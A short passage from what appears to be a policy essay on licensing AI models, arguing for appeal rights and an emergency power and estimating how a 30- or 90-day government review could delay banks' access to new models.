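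In June, officials used export controls to remove two products from the market without a published test the developer could have checked beforehand. A licensing law would at least have to state who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. The government may still need a way to act within days when someone discovers a dangerous bypass, but Congress could write an emergency power with the same protections.

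A licence could nevertheless make banks less safe if the review took too long. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model five months after the closed one is ready. If only officials could use the closed model during a 90-day review, banks would lose about three of those months. Even the 30 days in the June order could take up one month. Whether the review is voluntary or compulsory, officials could avoid much of this delay by letting suppliers of critical banking software use the model during the tests.
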